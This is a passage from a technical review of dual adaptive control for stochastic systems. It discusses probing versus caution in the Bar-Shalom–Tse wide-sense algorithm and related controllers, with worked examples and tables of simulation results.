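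Lindoff (1997) introduced the Adaptive Predictive Controller in his thesis, *On Parameter Estimation and Control of Time-Varying Stochastic Systems*, and derived an explicit control law for any prediction horizon. He included the controller in a large simulation study of suboptimal dual controllers and found that it worked well.

Researchers have applied both ways of rewarding information to more complicated plants. *Unscented transform based dual adaptive control of nonlinear MIMO systems* describes how Bugeja and Fabri applied the innovations cost to a mobile robot following a path. Král and Šimandl used the bicriterial cost for nonlinear plants with several inputs and outputs.

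### Local minima

A reward based on the next gain variance can give the cost two minima. In the turn-off example with ρ = 2, they are at −0.72 and +0.54, with costs of 3.70 and 3.95, and the cost rises to 4.01 between them. A descent search can therefore stop at +0.54, the worse minimum.

The optimal controller's cost can also have a second minimum, so a second minimum does not show that the reward is wrong. Removing the second minimum makes the calculation easier but may also remove the reason to probe at the target.

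Ritschel suggests replacing the added term with a second-order series expansion, which turns the whole cost into a parabola. Expanding around the cautious input works when the weight ρ is small. With ρ = 0.5, the approximation gives −0.189, and the exact minimum is −0.184. With ρ = 1, it gives −1.54 instead of −0.39 because the parabola does not level off as the true reward does. When ρ is above about 1.07, the approximate cost has no minimum.

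For a plant with one actuator, a direct search is safer. The cost is a function of a single number, u, however many parameters are unknown. The controller can evaluate the cost at a few hundred inputs on both sides of zero and choose the input with the lowest cost. The search requires a lot of computation only when there are many actuators or when the controller plans several inputs at once.

### Tuning

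The weight on information has to represent the value of better estimates at all later steps. That value changes with the hyperstate, so no constant weight can be correct for every hyperstate. The table shows which settings reproduce the optimal first input with two steps remaining, a constant gain and s = 1.

| State x | Estimate m | Optimal input | Weight ρ on the next variance | Innovation weight w | Bicriterial parameter η |
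|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±0.28 | 1.2 | none | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.52 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.24 | 2.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The bicriterial parameter varies least in these cases, but it does badly when the estimate is far from zero, because the interval depends only on the variance and not on the size of the estimate. With x = 1, m = 3 and s = 1, the cautious input of −0.30 is almost optimal. A half-width of 0.42 would add about 1.8 to the expected squared next state, although the optimal cost over both steps is only 2.21. The settings ρ = 1.3 and w = 0.82 change the input only to −0.34 and −0.33, which barely increases the expected cost.

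Large variances cause a related problem. If δ = 0.5s and m = 0.1, the loss that the probe adds at the next step, (m² + s)δ², is about 0.25 at s = 1 and about 16 at s = 4. The probe gets larger just when a smaller input would be enough to halve the variance. An upper limit on the half-width δ prevents this, and the engineer can use the formula for the added loss to choose the limit in advance.

Šimandl and colleagues criticise the innovations controller because none of its parameters directly controls the size of the probing, and its input stays between the cautious and the certainty-equivalence values. This criticism holds for innovation weights between 0 and 1. However, the value of the bicriterial parameter η depends on the units. If an engineer measures a valve opening in per cent instead of as a fraction, the input values grow by a factor of 100 and the gain variance shrinks by a factor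 of 10,000. To keep the same physical probe, η has to increase by a factor of a million. The innovation weight has no units and stays the same.

Published values of η therefore range widely. Flídr and Šimandl used 5.7 and 1.5, Królikowski and Horla used 0.2, and Šimandl and colleagues used 0.0005 in their first test. The last value is so small partly because tr P was the sum of the variances of all the weights in two neural networks.

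Šimandl and colleagues searched for the best η and the best innovation weight, 0.90, and then compared the controllers at those settings. The comparison is fair to both methods, but an engineer with an unknown plant cannot run the same search. Królikowski and Horla call the innovations controller a good approximation and report that it is quite sensitive to its weight.

### Looking beyond the next step

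A fixed reward for information still encourages probing at the last step, when information has no further use. For a task of known length, the engineer can reduce the reward's weight towards zero as the end approaches. This schedule does not account for whether the next few disturbances will provide the same information without probing, or whether the gain will drift before the new estimate becomes useful.

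One response is to calculate the cost of a second step and use the reward to account for the rest. In *Suboptimal Dual Control Algorithms for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems Under Input Constraint*, Królikowski and Horla (2009) added the innovation reward to a two-stage controller. They used the same plant as in 2007 and again chose a weight of 0.98. When they computed the inputs without the limit and then clipped them, the controller performed better with the reward than without it.

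They also solved the two-step problem with the limit included in the optimisation. To their surprise, this gave clearly worse control than clipping. The two-step cost is itself an approximation, so minimising it more exactly need not improve control of the plant. Neither of their studies reports averages over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how general this result is.

Other designs drop the separate reward. *An adaptive dual controller for a MIMO-ARMA system* (1989) treats plants with several inputs and outputs and constant unknown parameters. In many of its examples, the one-step cautious controller turned off and converged very slowly. The dual controller uses a two-step horizon, which adds correction terms to the numerator and denominator of the cautious law. Flídr and Šimandl, in *Implicit Dual Controller based on Stochastic Integration Rule*, also carry out two stages of the Bellman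 recursion. They approximate the expectations numerically and find the input with an iterative search, so caution and probing both follow from the cost of control.

According to Lindoff and colleagues, planning further ahead is difficult because the exact problem alternates between minimisations and averages. Rathousky avoids this by extending the bicriterial idea to several steps. His algorithms use the information matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, to estimate how much information a whole sequence of inputs would provide.

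## Planning for future learning with the Bar-Shalom–Tse algorithm

A cost-augmented controller needs a weight on information, and no constant weight suits every hyperstate. In 1973, Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier published a method that calculates the value of information from the control cost. At each step, the controller plans the remaining inputs, predicts how accurate its estimates will be along that plan, and calculates how much the remaining uncertainty will add to the control cost. The method is known as wide-sense dual control because it describes the belief only by its mean and covariance.

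### One decision, step by step

The controller first appends the unknown parameters to the state. In the running example, the augmented state is (x, b), and a constant gain obeys b(k+1) = b(k). The augmented plant is nonlinear, so the exact belief about its state is usually not Gaussian.

An extended Kalman filter linearizes the plant model at the current estimate, then updates the mean and covariance as if the belief were Gaussian. Tse also allows other filters, and his experiments used a second-order filter, which partly accounts for curvature.

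To choose an input, the controller repeats the following calculation:

1. Pick a candidate input, beginning with the certainty-equivalence input.
2. Predict the next augmented state and its covariance under this input.
3. From the predicted state, compute the later inputs that would be best if the estimates were exact and there were no noise. These inputs and the resulting states form the nominal trajectory.
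4. Compute the covariances that the filter would report along the nominal trajectory.
5. Add the cost of the nominal trajectory to the expected cost of deviating from it.
6. Try another candidate, and stop when the search has found the lowest total.

The controller applies the best candidate input, measures the output, updates its belief and repeats the process. It searches only for the current input, because formulas supply the later ones. With one actuator, the search is therefore one-dimensional for any horizon length. The search still takes most of the computing time, because each candidate needs its own nominal trajectory and covariances.

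### The cost of deviating from the plan

Noise and wrong estimates will push the state away from the nominal trajectory, and the later inputs will respond. The algorithm approximates the cost of such a deviation, δz, by a quadratic function whose curvature is a matrix K. It computes K backwards from the last step:

K(j) = Aᵀ[K(j+1) − K(j+1)B(BᵀK(j+1)B + U)⁻¹BᵀK(j+1)]A + W

A and B describe how small changes in the augmented state and the input affect the next augmented state. W and U weight the state and the input in the cost. The cost does not weight the parameters, so their entries in W are zero. Engineers use the same recursion for linear plants with known parameters, but here A contains the nominal inputs, which is how errors in the parameters affect the cost.

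Let Σ(j+1|j) be the covariance before the measurement at step j+1 and Σ(j+1|j+1) the covariance after it. Up to a constant factor, the expected cost of the deviations is the sum over the remaining steps of

tr{W Σ(j|j) + K(j+1)[Σ(j+1|j) − Σ(j+1|j+1)]}

plus a final term for the uncertainty in the last state.

The running example shows what this formula does. Let ū(j) be the nominal input and δu(j) the later adjustment to it. If the gain is constant, a deviation obeys

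δx(j+1) = δx(j) + m δu(j) + ū(j)(b − m) + e(j)

This equation omits the product (b − m)δu(j), which is small if both factors are small. By step j, the controller will have a better estimate of b and can choose δu(j) to cancel the predictable part of the deviation. This leaves the new noise and ū(j) times the remaining error in the gain estimate. The expected square of this remainder is s(j)ū(j)² + 1.

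The running example has no charge on the input, so the nominal plan cancels the predicted state x̄ = x + m u in one step, using the input −x̄/m. With two steps left, the approximate cost of a candidate u is

J(u) ≈ x̄² + s u² + 2 + [s/(1 + s u²)](x̄/m)²

The last term is the next gain variance multiplied by a weight, the same form as the reward in a cost-augmented controller. Here the weight is the square of the next planned input instead of a value the designer chooses, so knowledge of the gain is worth more when the planned input is large.

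### Forecasting covariances before the data exist

In the running example, the next variance does not depend on the next measurement. The variance two steps from now also depends on the next input, which the controller will choose after that measurement, so the algorithm assumes the nominal input. With an extended Kalman filter, the covariance also depends on the point at which the filter linearises the plant, and the algorithm uses the nominal state as that point.

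Only the covariance changes along the nominal trajectory, so the algorithm does not have to forecast changes in the mean. Klenske and Hennig explain that the controller predicts measurements that agree with its current estimate, which makes the expected change in the estimate zero.

### Tse's guidance experiment

Tse tested the algorithm on a linear plant with three states and six unknown constant parameters. The controller received noisy measurements of only one state and had 20 steps to bring the plant from rest to a target. The cost was half the sum of the squared final miss and 0.001 times the squared inputs.

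In both tasks, the same state had to reach 20. The other two states could end anywhere in the first task but had to finish at zero in the second. Tse ran each controller 20 times on each task, with the same noise samples.

| | Known parameters | Certainty equivalence | Wide-sense dual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First task** | | | |
| Average cost | 6 | 114 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of cost | 6 | 140 | 16 |
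| Highest cost | 20 | 458 | 53 |
| Average squared miss | 12 | 225 | 22 |
| Weighted input energy before the last step | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| **Second task** | | | |
| Average cost | 15 | 104 | 28 |
| Standard deviation of cost | 9 | 114 | 11 |
| Highest cost | 35 | 445 | 62 |
| Average squared miss | 28 | 192 | 32 |
| Weighted input energy before the last step | 1 | 7 | 12 |

In the first task, applying no input would give a cost of at least 200. Certainty equivalence removed less than half of that cost on average, while the dual controller performed nearly as well as possible with known parameters.

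Certainty equivalence did slightly better on the second, harder task, which Tse attributes to accidental learning. The controller used roughly the same input energy in both tasks up to about step 12. In the first task, it could then delay large inputs almost until the end, because a single state can be corrected late. Moving all three states to a chosen point takes three steps, so in the second task the controller began applying large inputs earlier. Those inputs improved its estimates of the gains in time for the final corrections.

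The dual controller applied more energy at the beginning of the second task than at the beginning of the first, where accurate parameters mattered less. The backward recursion makes the first decision depend on the final requirement. If the plan contains large inputs near the end, errors in the gains will add heavily to the cost there, and an early experiment can reduce those errors before the inputs are due. Early experiments also added little to the cost in this problem, because the cost did not depend on the state until the last step and an input of 10 added only 0.05.

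The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 20 runs. In the first task, the standard error of the certainty-equivalence average is about 31. The difference of 100 is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the true parameters were the same in every run and lay between 1.3 and 2.8 standard deviations from their initial estimates. The experiment therefore shows how the controllers recover from one rather poor set of estimates, and does not measure their average performance over the initial belief.

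Tse did not include a cautious controller, so the averages don't separate the benefit of caution from that of probing. Before the last step, the dual controller used about twice as much input energy as certainty equivalence. Caution alone would normally reduce input energy, so the increase suggests that probing was important.

One run on a UNIVAC 1108 took 3 seconds with known parameters, 6 seconds with certainty equivalence and 45 seconds with dual control. The dual control run took just over 2 seconds per decision, using a program that Tse had not optimised. He thought the method suited problems with hours or days between decisions, such as those in economics, but that plants with sampling times of seconds or less needed a faster version.

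Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1981) applied the algorithm to a faster problem in *Stochastic Control and Identification Enhancement for the Flutter Suppression Problem*. When an aircraft releases a load from its wing, the wing's damping and its response to control can change abruptly. In one simulated run, the damping changed from stable to unstable and the control gain fell to a sixth of its previous value. The dual controller identified the new damping sooner than the certainty-equivalence controller and had a lower cost. Bar-Shalom and Molusis simulated only a few such runs and noted that a proper assessment would need many more.

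### Choosing between several possible models

A mean and covariance describe some kinds of uncertainty badly. If the gain is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean is zero, which is not a possible value. *A Multiple Model Adaptive Dual Control Algorithm for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Parameters* (Wenk and Bar-Shalom, 1980) treats plants whose parameters match one of several known models. The belief is then a list of probabilities, one for each model.

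With two models, the algorithm must predict how the probability of the first model will change after the next measurement. The exact distribution of the new probability is hard to work with, so the algorithm replaces it with two values, one above and one below the current probability. It chooses them to have the same mean and mean square as the exact distribution.

Either measurement value can occur whichever model is true, which gives four cases. The measurement may point towards the correct model or away from it. For each case, the algorithm simulates the later learning and control without noise, then averages the four costs, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the wide-sense algorithm, which keeps its expected estimate fixed, this one explicitly considers what happens if the next measurement points to the wrong model.

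One published calculation shows how planning for future learning affects a single decision. With an input of 4.3, the expected cost was 127. Most of the avoidable cost came from the case in which the controller was misled and recovered too slowly, which had a cost of 2,090. Raising the input to 4.9 reduced the cost of that case to 182 and the expected cost to 70. At 5.9, the expected cost rose to 71 because the extra information no longer justified the larger input.

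For more than two models, the algorithm calculates a cost for each pair and combines the results. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models require 45 cost calculations for every candidate input.

Wenk and Bar-Shalom compared the algorithm with certainty equivalence and with a weighted controller, which computes the best input for each model and averages these inputs by probability. The plant was equally likely to have either of two sets of input coefficients, and its output had to follow a target for five steps, with the last step penalized most heavily. They tested each controller on the same 200 sets of disturbances.

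They then compared the controllers' costs run by run, which removes much of the variation caused by easy and difficult disturbances. A controller counted as better if the average difference exceeded 1.65 times its standard error, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The dual controller's average cost was 33% lower than that of certainty equivalence and 31% lower than that of the weighted controller, and both differences passed the test. The weighted controller's average cost was 2% lower than that of certainty equivalence, but this difference did not pass.

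In a second example, with different targets and cost weights, the dual controller halved the weighted controller's cost. These results are statistically stronger than Tse's, but the test conditions favoured dual control in two ways. The true plant was always one of the listed models, and the heavy final penalty after only five steps left little time for accidental learning. Wenk and Bar-Shalom name a heavy final penalty and a short control period as the conditions in which active learning should help.

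The weighted controller also differs from a cautious controller. Suppose that the gain in the running example is either 1 or 0.1, with equal probability. The best inputs for the two models are −x and −10x, so the weighted controller applies their average, −5.5x. A cautious controller, which minimises the expected squared next state, applies only −1.09x. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement a cautious controller would have achieved.

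Wenk and Bar-Shalom (1981) extended the method to plants with several inputs and outputs in *Model Adaptive Dual Control of MIMO Stochastic Systems*. In a similar test, the average cost was 61 with known parameters, 269 with certainty equivalence, 223 with the weighted controller and 110 with dual control.

### A formula instead of a search

Searching over candidate inputs takes a lot of computation. Bar-Shalom, Mookerjee and Molusis (1982), in *A Linear Feedback Dual Controller for a Class of Stochastic Systems*, replaced the search with a correction to the cautious law. They began with a memoryless plant, x(k+1) = b u(k) + noise, and a horizon of two steps. The steps are linked only by what the controller learns about b from the first input.

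The second input is the cautious one, so its expected cost is a known function of the gain estimate m and the variance s. The method replaces this function with its tangent. With a target w, equal charges of 1 on the squared errors and no input charge, the first input becomes

u = m w/[m² + s + (J_s − J_m)s_u]

J_s is the rate at which the later cost changes with the gain variance, and J_m is the rate at which it changes with the square of the estimate. s_u is the change in the next variance per unit of u². The method evaluates all three at a nominal input, such as the cautious one. More uncertainty raises the later cost, a larger estimate lowers it, and a larger input lowers the variance, so the product (J_s − J_m)s_u is negative and offsets some of the caution contributed by s.

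For m = 0.5, s = 1, noise variance 1 and a target of 1 at both steps, the cautious input is 0.40 and the formula gives 0.86. With a target of 2, the correction exceeds m² + s and the denominator becomes negative. The formula then gives −2.1, although the estimate implies a positive input. The approximate cost has no minimum here, as with the innovations controller when its weight is too high. A program that uses the formula must check that the denominator is positive.

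Bar-Shalom and colleagues used a multi-input version of the algorithm to reduce helicopter vibration. Small, rapid movements of the rotor blades can cancel part of the vibration, but their effect is uncertain. The simplified model had two control inputs, two measures of vibration and six unknown coefficients. The table gives average costs over 100 runs. The extra-probing controller doubles the correction term.

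| Controller | Cost of the first step | Cost of the tenth step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 8.98 | 0.13 | 15.17 |
| Cautious | 1.72 | 0.38 | 8.43 |
| Dual | 1.84 | 0.29 | 7.43 |
| Dual with extra probing | 2.07 | 0.27 | 7.22 |

This comparison includes the cautious controller that is missing from Tse's experiment. Most of the reduction relative to certainty equivalence came from caution, and probing lowered the total by a further 12% to 14%. Probing slightly increased vibration at the first step for both dual controllers, but their advantage over the cautious controller was statistically significant from the fourth step on.

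The certainty-equivalence controller learned fastest and had the least vibration at the tenth step. It did so by applying very large inputs at the beginning, which a real helicopter could not tolerate.

Molusis, Mookerjee and Bar-Shalom (1984) developed the idea further in *Dual Adaptive Control Based upon Sensitivity Functions*. Their controller corrects both the numerator and the denominator of the cautious law, and it can handle both constant and rapidly varying parameters. In their simulations, it outperformed both the cautious controller and the 1982 controller. The 1989 dual controller for plants with several inputs and outputs uses the same kind of corrections.

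### Gaussian processes and neural networks

The original algorithm assumes that the engineer knows the form of the plant's equations and lacks only a few coefficients. Klenske and Hennig extended it to plants whose response is an unknown curve. They used three kinds of model:

- a weighted sum of chosen functions, in which the weights are the unknown parameters
- a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions
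- a small neural network, whose weights the extended Kalman filter updates after every measurement.

An exact Gaussian process requires more computation with every new data point, so Klenske and Hennig approximated it with a fixed number of sine and cosine functions. The controller also needs a numerical optimiser to find the nominal trajectory of a nonlinear plant, because the formulas for linear plants do not apply.

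The experiments compared the dual controller with certainty equivalence and with a controller that adds an exploration bonus, a fixed reward for reducing parameter variance. An oracle controller, given the true parameters, showed the best achievable performance. The first experiment used a scalar plant with an unknown gain, and the others used a cart on a rail whose slope varied with position. Each experiment had 50 runs, and the table gives average costs with standard deviations in brackets.

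| Experiment | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | Exploration bonus | Dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar plant, two steps | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.84 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.43) |
| Cart with a cost-free period | 1.75 (0.33) | 2.49 (0.74) | 2.64 (0.37) | 1.96 (0.34) |
| Cart with an irrelevant parameter | 7.15 (3.85) | 15.72 (5.20) | 20.88 (6.74) | 14.33 (5.40) |
| Cart with assumed drift | 0.66 (0.51) | 1.76 (0.90) | 84.91 (6.77) | 1.62 (0.56) |

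In the second experiment, the cart first had to stay in place. Its position was then not penalized for a period, after which it had to make large, precise movements. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, when exploration was heavily penalized. The dual controller waited for the penalty-free period and then explored strongly. Certainty equivalence gave little reason to move the cart early on, so that controller began the large movements with a poor model.

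In the third experiment, which used the neural network, the cart's path crossed only one of two uneven parts of the rail. The exploration bonus rewarded knowledge of both parts equally, so the controller with the bonus sometimes explored the part that the cart would never cross. The dual controller explored only the relevant part, because errors elsewhere did not affect the cost of its planned path.

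In the fourth, the model had drifting parameters, although the true parameters were constant. The cart passed one uneven part and then stayed at another. The controller with the bonus kept returning to exploration as its uncertainty grew, and its average cost was about 50 times that of the other learning controllers. The dual controller let uncertainty grow about the part it had left behind.

The controllers' behaviour in these experiments is more convincing than most of the cost differences. The dual controller's advantage over certainty equivalence is more than four standard errors in the second experiment, but less than one and a half in the other three if the runs are treated as independent. All the controllers used the same random seeds, so a run-by-run comparison might be more sensitive, but Klenske and Hennig do not report one. They also did not include a cautious controller. They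 describe their plants as very simple and name the computing load as the main obstacle for plants with more dimensions.

### What the second-order approximation can miss

The approximation works best when the true trajectory stays near the nominal one. Bar-Shalom called the quality of the second-order expansions an open question that only extensive simulation could answer. The running example has an exact two-step solution, which allows a direct check. The table compares this solution with the input that minimises the approximate cost J(u) given earlier, for s = 1 and a constant gain. All costs in the table are exact expected costs over two steps.

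| State x | Estimate m | Optimal first input | Cost | Wide-sense first input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.30 | 2.21 | −0.30 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.24 | 8.05 | −1.72 | 8.45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.52 | 4.79 | −2.8 | 11.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | ±0.26 | 2.97 | 0 | 2.99 |

The two laws agree when the estimate is good, but the wide-sense controller probes far too much when the estimate is small. At x = 1 and m = 0.1, the nominal plan divides the state by 0.1, so it contains an input close to −10 unless the first input reduces the state substantially. The approximation calculates the cost of gain uncertainty as if this input would be applied, which makes a large experiment appear worthwhile. The controller would not actually apply such an input if the gain were still uncertain. The wide-sense controller does worse than a cautious one in this row, and slightly worse in the row for m = 0.5. The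 cautious controller's two-step costs are 4.96 and 8.41.

Penalizing the input reduces this error. With a penalty of 1 per squared unit of input, the last nominal input at m = 0.1 is only about 0.1 times the predicted state. Klenske and Hennig used such a penalty in their scalar experiment, and their approximate cost curve was close to the one they obtained by sampling.

When the state is on target (x = 0), the approximation errs in the opposite direction. The nominal plan then consists of zero inputs, so an error in the gain adds nothing to the approximate cost. The approximate cost of applying no input is 2, but the exact cost is 2.99. The difference of 0.99 comes from having to correct the next disturbance with an uncertain gain, an effect represented by the product (b − m)δu, which the expansion dropped. A longer horizon doesn't help, because every further step of the nominal plan also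 has zero input and adds only a constant. The wide-sense controller therefore never probes at x = 0 in this example, even when a better estimate of the gain would help it correct many later disturbances.

The algorithm's forecast of learning also leaves out the information that will come from correcting ordinary disturbances, because the nominal trajectory contains no such corrections. The method suits Tse's tasks better than steady regulation because reaching the distant target requires large, predictable inputs, which the nominal plan includes.

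A plan built around the current mean also does not account for how the controller would act if its estimate changed sign. With m = 0.1 and s = 1, the nominal trajectory assumes a gain of 0.1 throughout, although a negative gain is almost as likely as a positive one. The multiple-model algorithm can represent both signs separately if the engineer can list suitable models beforehand.

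## Judging in advance whether probing will pay

A dual controller takes more work to design and run than a cautious one, so it helps to know beforehand whether probing is likely to lower the cost. In 1976, Bar-Shalom and Tse split the approximate cost in their algorithm into three parts. An engineer can judge whether probing is likely to help by plotting these parts against the first input before the plant runs.

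### The deterministic, caution and probing parts

At step k of a task with N steps, the approximate cost of an input u is

J(u) = J_D + J_C + J_P

The deterministic part, J_D, is the cost of applying u and then following the nominal trajectory, with exact estimates and no disturbances. The caution part is

J_C = ½ tr[K(k+1) Σ(k+1|k)] + ½ × the sum of tr[K(j+1) Q(j)]

and the probing part is

J_P = ½ × the sum of tr[M(j) Σ(j|j)]

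Both sums run from j = k+1 to N−1. As in the algorithm, K is the curvature of the future cost, Σ(k+1|k) is the covariance of the augmented state before the next measurement, and Σ(j|j) is the covariance after the measurement at step j. Q(j) is the covariance of the disturbances and of any parameter drift, and M(j) is the cost of the remaining estimation errors per unit of covariance.

The last weight is M = GᵀRG, where G is the controller's gain for correcting deviations from the plan and R is the curvature of the future cost with respect to the input. If the estimate is wrong by ε, the correction is wrong by Gε, and R determines how much this error adds to the cost. The probing part is therefore the expected cost of errors in later corrections caused by the remaining estimation error.

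In the running example with two steps left and a constant gain, the three parts are

J_D = (x + m u)²

J_C = s u² + 2

J_P = [s/(1 + s u²)] (x + m u)²/m²

In the caution part, the present input multiplies s by u² but cannot change s, which comes from past data. In the probing part, the input reduces the variance itself.

To plot the parts, the engineer evaluates them for a range of inputs on both sides of zero and draws the three curves and their sum. The algorithm already computes these values in its search. The table gives five points on the curves for x = 2, m = 0.5 and s = 1.

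| First input | Deterministic | Caution | Probing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 21.1 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| −0.8 (cautious) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 11.4 |
| −1.72 (lowest total) | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| −4 (certainty equivalence) | 0 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |

The probing part makes up 73% of the total at zero input, 17% at the best input and 0% at the certainty-equivalence input. Saying that probing dominates a problem therefore means little without specifying the input.

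The probing part can also fall for reasons other than learning. Between inputs of 0 and −1.72, it drops from 16 to 1.3. If the gain variance stayed at 1, it would still drop to 5.2, because a smaller predicted state needs a smaller correction at the next step. Learning accounts for only the remaining 3.9 of the drop. Bar-Shalom later pointed out that even an input with no dual effect may change the weights on future uncertainty. An engineer can separate the two influences by recomputing the probing curve with the variance held at its present value.

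### Bar-Shalom's three classes

In 1981, Bar-Shalom used the split to sort control problems into three classes, according to which part dominates. He gave an example of each.

Bar-Shalom's example of a problem dominated by probing was Tse's terminal guidance task, where the probing part was about 80% of the total cost. He put the dual controller's improvement over certainty equivalence at around 85%. Tse's averages, 114 for certainty equivalence and 14 for the dual controller, give 88%. Bar-Shalom took the closeness of the 80% and 85% figures as an explanation of the improvement.

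The explanation is reasonable for this task, but the two percentages needn't agree in general, because one is a share of a predicted cost and the other is a reduction in the average simulated cost. In the running example, probing makes up 17% of the predicted cost at the chosen input. Over two steps, that input's cost is still less than half that of the certainty-equivalence input, mainly because the chosen input is smaller. The cautious input has a slightly lower cost than either, as the comparison with the exact solution showed.

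The other two examples were models of the United States economy, controlled through government spending over seven quarters. The cost function penalised deviations of national product, investment and consumption from their targets in every quarter. One model, which Kendrick had estimated by ordinary least squares, had three states and five unknown parameters. Its caution part dominated and its probing part was negligible. Both parts favoured a smaller first input than certainty equivalence would give, so they did not conflict.

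Wall's model had eleven states, including changes in and earlier values of the same three variables, but only three unknown parameters. He estimated the model by full-information maximum likelihood, which fits all the equations together. The deterministic part dominated in this model, and the dual controller's first input was almost the same as under certainty equivalence.

Both models came from the same data, so the class describes a model and its assumed uncertainties, not the economy. Treating a coefficient as known removes its uncertainty from the calculation, but the coefficient may still be wrong. A problem that looks deterministic may therefore need another check with more coefficients treated as unknown.

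### Choosing a controller from the plot

The three classes suggest a simple rule:

- If the deterministic part dominates, use certainty equivalence.
- If the caution part dominates and the probing part is small or nearly flat, use a cautious controller.
- If the probing part is large and better estimates would reduce it substantially, consider a dual controller.

Bar-Shalom compared his classes with a view Wonham had expressed about ten years earlier. Wonham held that stochastic feedback control usually improves only marginally on a controller that ignores randomness. He added that the relative improvement may be large if the disturbances are very strong, but that the system is then useless anyway. Bar-Shalom matched weak disturbances with the deterministic class and very strong ones with the caution-dominated class. Neither case covers the probing-dominated class, in which the initial uncertainty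 is large but the controller can remove much of it in time. Wonham had thought that dual control might turn out to be useful, although nobody knew then whether suitable problems existed.

The guidance task shows that they do, but not that they are common, because its late deadline and almost unpenalized inputs made early experiments unusually attractive.

The rule also needs care with constant terms. *The DUAL Approach in an Infinite Horizon Model* (Amman and Tucci, 2017) derives the three parts for a task that never ends, in which each step counts 5% less than the one before. Its numerical example has the same plant as the running example, with a gain estimate of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The caution part is 0.119u² + 9.5, where 9.5 is the discounted cost of all future disturbances, which no input can change. The corresponding constant in the two-step version is 1.

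At x = 1, their formulas give a best input of about 1.28 and a total cost of 9.8, 99% of which comes from the caution part. Without the constant 9.5, about 0.30 remains, and roughly two thirds of that is caution. An engineer who compares shares of the total could therefore label almost any long task caution-dominated. It is safer to remove the constants and compare how much each curve rises or falls over the inputs being considered.

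### How the two minima move

The probing part can give the total cost two minima, because large inputs of either sign provide information. Bar-Shalom examined this with a two-step problem that penalizes only the final state and the inputs. The plant is x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + b u(k) + e(k), with x(0) = 1, and the cost is ½[W x(2)² + 0.1(u(0)² + u(1)²)]. He varied the terminal weight W and the noise variance.

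The table applies the formulas for the three parts to this plant, with a gain estimate of 0.6 and a gain variance of 0.5. If the estimate were −0.6, every input would change sign and the costs would stay the same.

| Terminal weight W | Noise variance | Inputs at the minima | Cost at the minima | Highest cost between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 | – |
| 10 | 0.2 | −1.1 and +1.7 | 1.12 and 2.65 | 3.10 |
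| 100 | 0.2 | −1.2 and +4.1 | 10.1 and 19.8 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | −1.1 and +2.0 | 1.11 and 2.94 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 2 | −1.2 and +7.0 | 100.3 and 165.7 | 166.5 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.1 | 10.2 | – |

As the terminal weight W increases, the second minimum appears and then moves outwards. When W = 1, an accurate final correction doesn't justify a large experiment. When W = 100, the final correction matters so much that even an input in the wrong direction, which increases the deviation, can be better than a small input that leaves the gain unknown.

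The controller needs a larger input to identify the gain when there is more noise. With a noise variance of 0.02, a moderate input identifies the gain well, so the second minimum lies closer to zero and the cost rises steeply between the two minima. With a variance of 2, the input must be much larger, so the second minimum is far away and very shallow if W = 100, and it disappears if W = 10. Bar-Shalom found the same pattern at a high terminal weight. Low noise gave two sharp minima around a high peak at zero input, while high noise gave a relatively flat curve with two minima far apart.

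The minima have different causes. At W = 10 and a noise variance of 0.2, the input of −1.1 brings the predicted next state to 0.04, so the last step needs hardly any correction. It also reduces the gain variance from 0.5 to 0.12, but the weight on that variance falls by a factor of about 300, so this minimum is mostly the result of ordinary control. The input of +1.7 raises the predicted state to 1.7, which requires a larger last correction, and is attractive only because it reduces the gain variance to 0.06.

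In this example, a descent search from the certainty-equivalence input of −0.38 reaches the better minimum, but one that starts at +1 ends at +1.7, where the cost is more than twice as high. Searching both sides of zero avoids this error only if the search range includes the outer minimum, whose location depends on the terminal weight and the noise.

For one state and one unknown gain, the controller can avoid the search. In Amman and Tucci's formulas, the deterministic and caution parts of the cost are quadratic in the first input, and the probing part is a ratio of two quadratics. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero and clearing the fraction gives a polynomial of degree at most five. A standard root-finder returns all its real roots, and the controller compares the costs at those roots and at any input limits.

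Economists first found the multiple minima numerically. *Nonconvexities in Stochastic Control Models* (Amman and Kendrick, 1995) reports that Mizrach confirmed them analytically in 1991 and traced them to the probing part. Amman and Kendrick described the shape of the probing function and concluded that an algorithm could use that shape to find the global optimum. They also found that the caution part was a second source of nonconvexity.

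The two-step problem shows how this second source arises. When W = 1, the coefficient of u² in the caution part is −0.012. Sufficiently large inputs of either sign therefore lower the caution part, so even this part can favour larger inputs. The input charge outweighs this effect, and the total still has a single minimum.

### Comparing the forecast with the optimum

The classification is only as accurate as the approximate cost, so Bar-Shalom and Tse's comparison with the optimum is an important check. They used the plant x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + c + e(k), where the known constant c pushes the state away from its target. Each task had two steps, and the initial gain variance was 0.5.

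They calculated the first input with several methods and always used the cautious law for the second, where it is optimal. Then they estimated the expected cost of each first input from 10,000 simulated runs, using the same random numbers for every input, and searched for the input with the lowest average cost. The open-loop feedback controller ignores the measurement between the two inputs when it chooses the first, so it is cautious but doesn't probe.

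| Case | Certainty equivalence | Open-loop feedback | Wide-sense dual | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input charge of 1, a = 0.7, c = 3.5 | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| 2. As case 1, input charge of 0.2 | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
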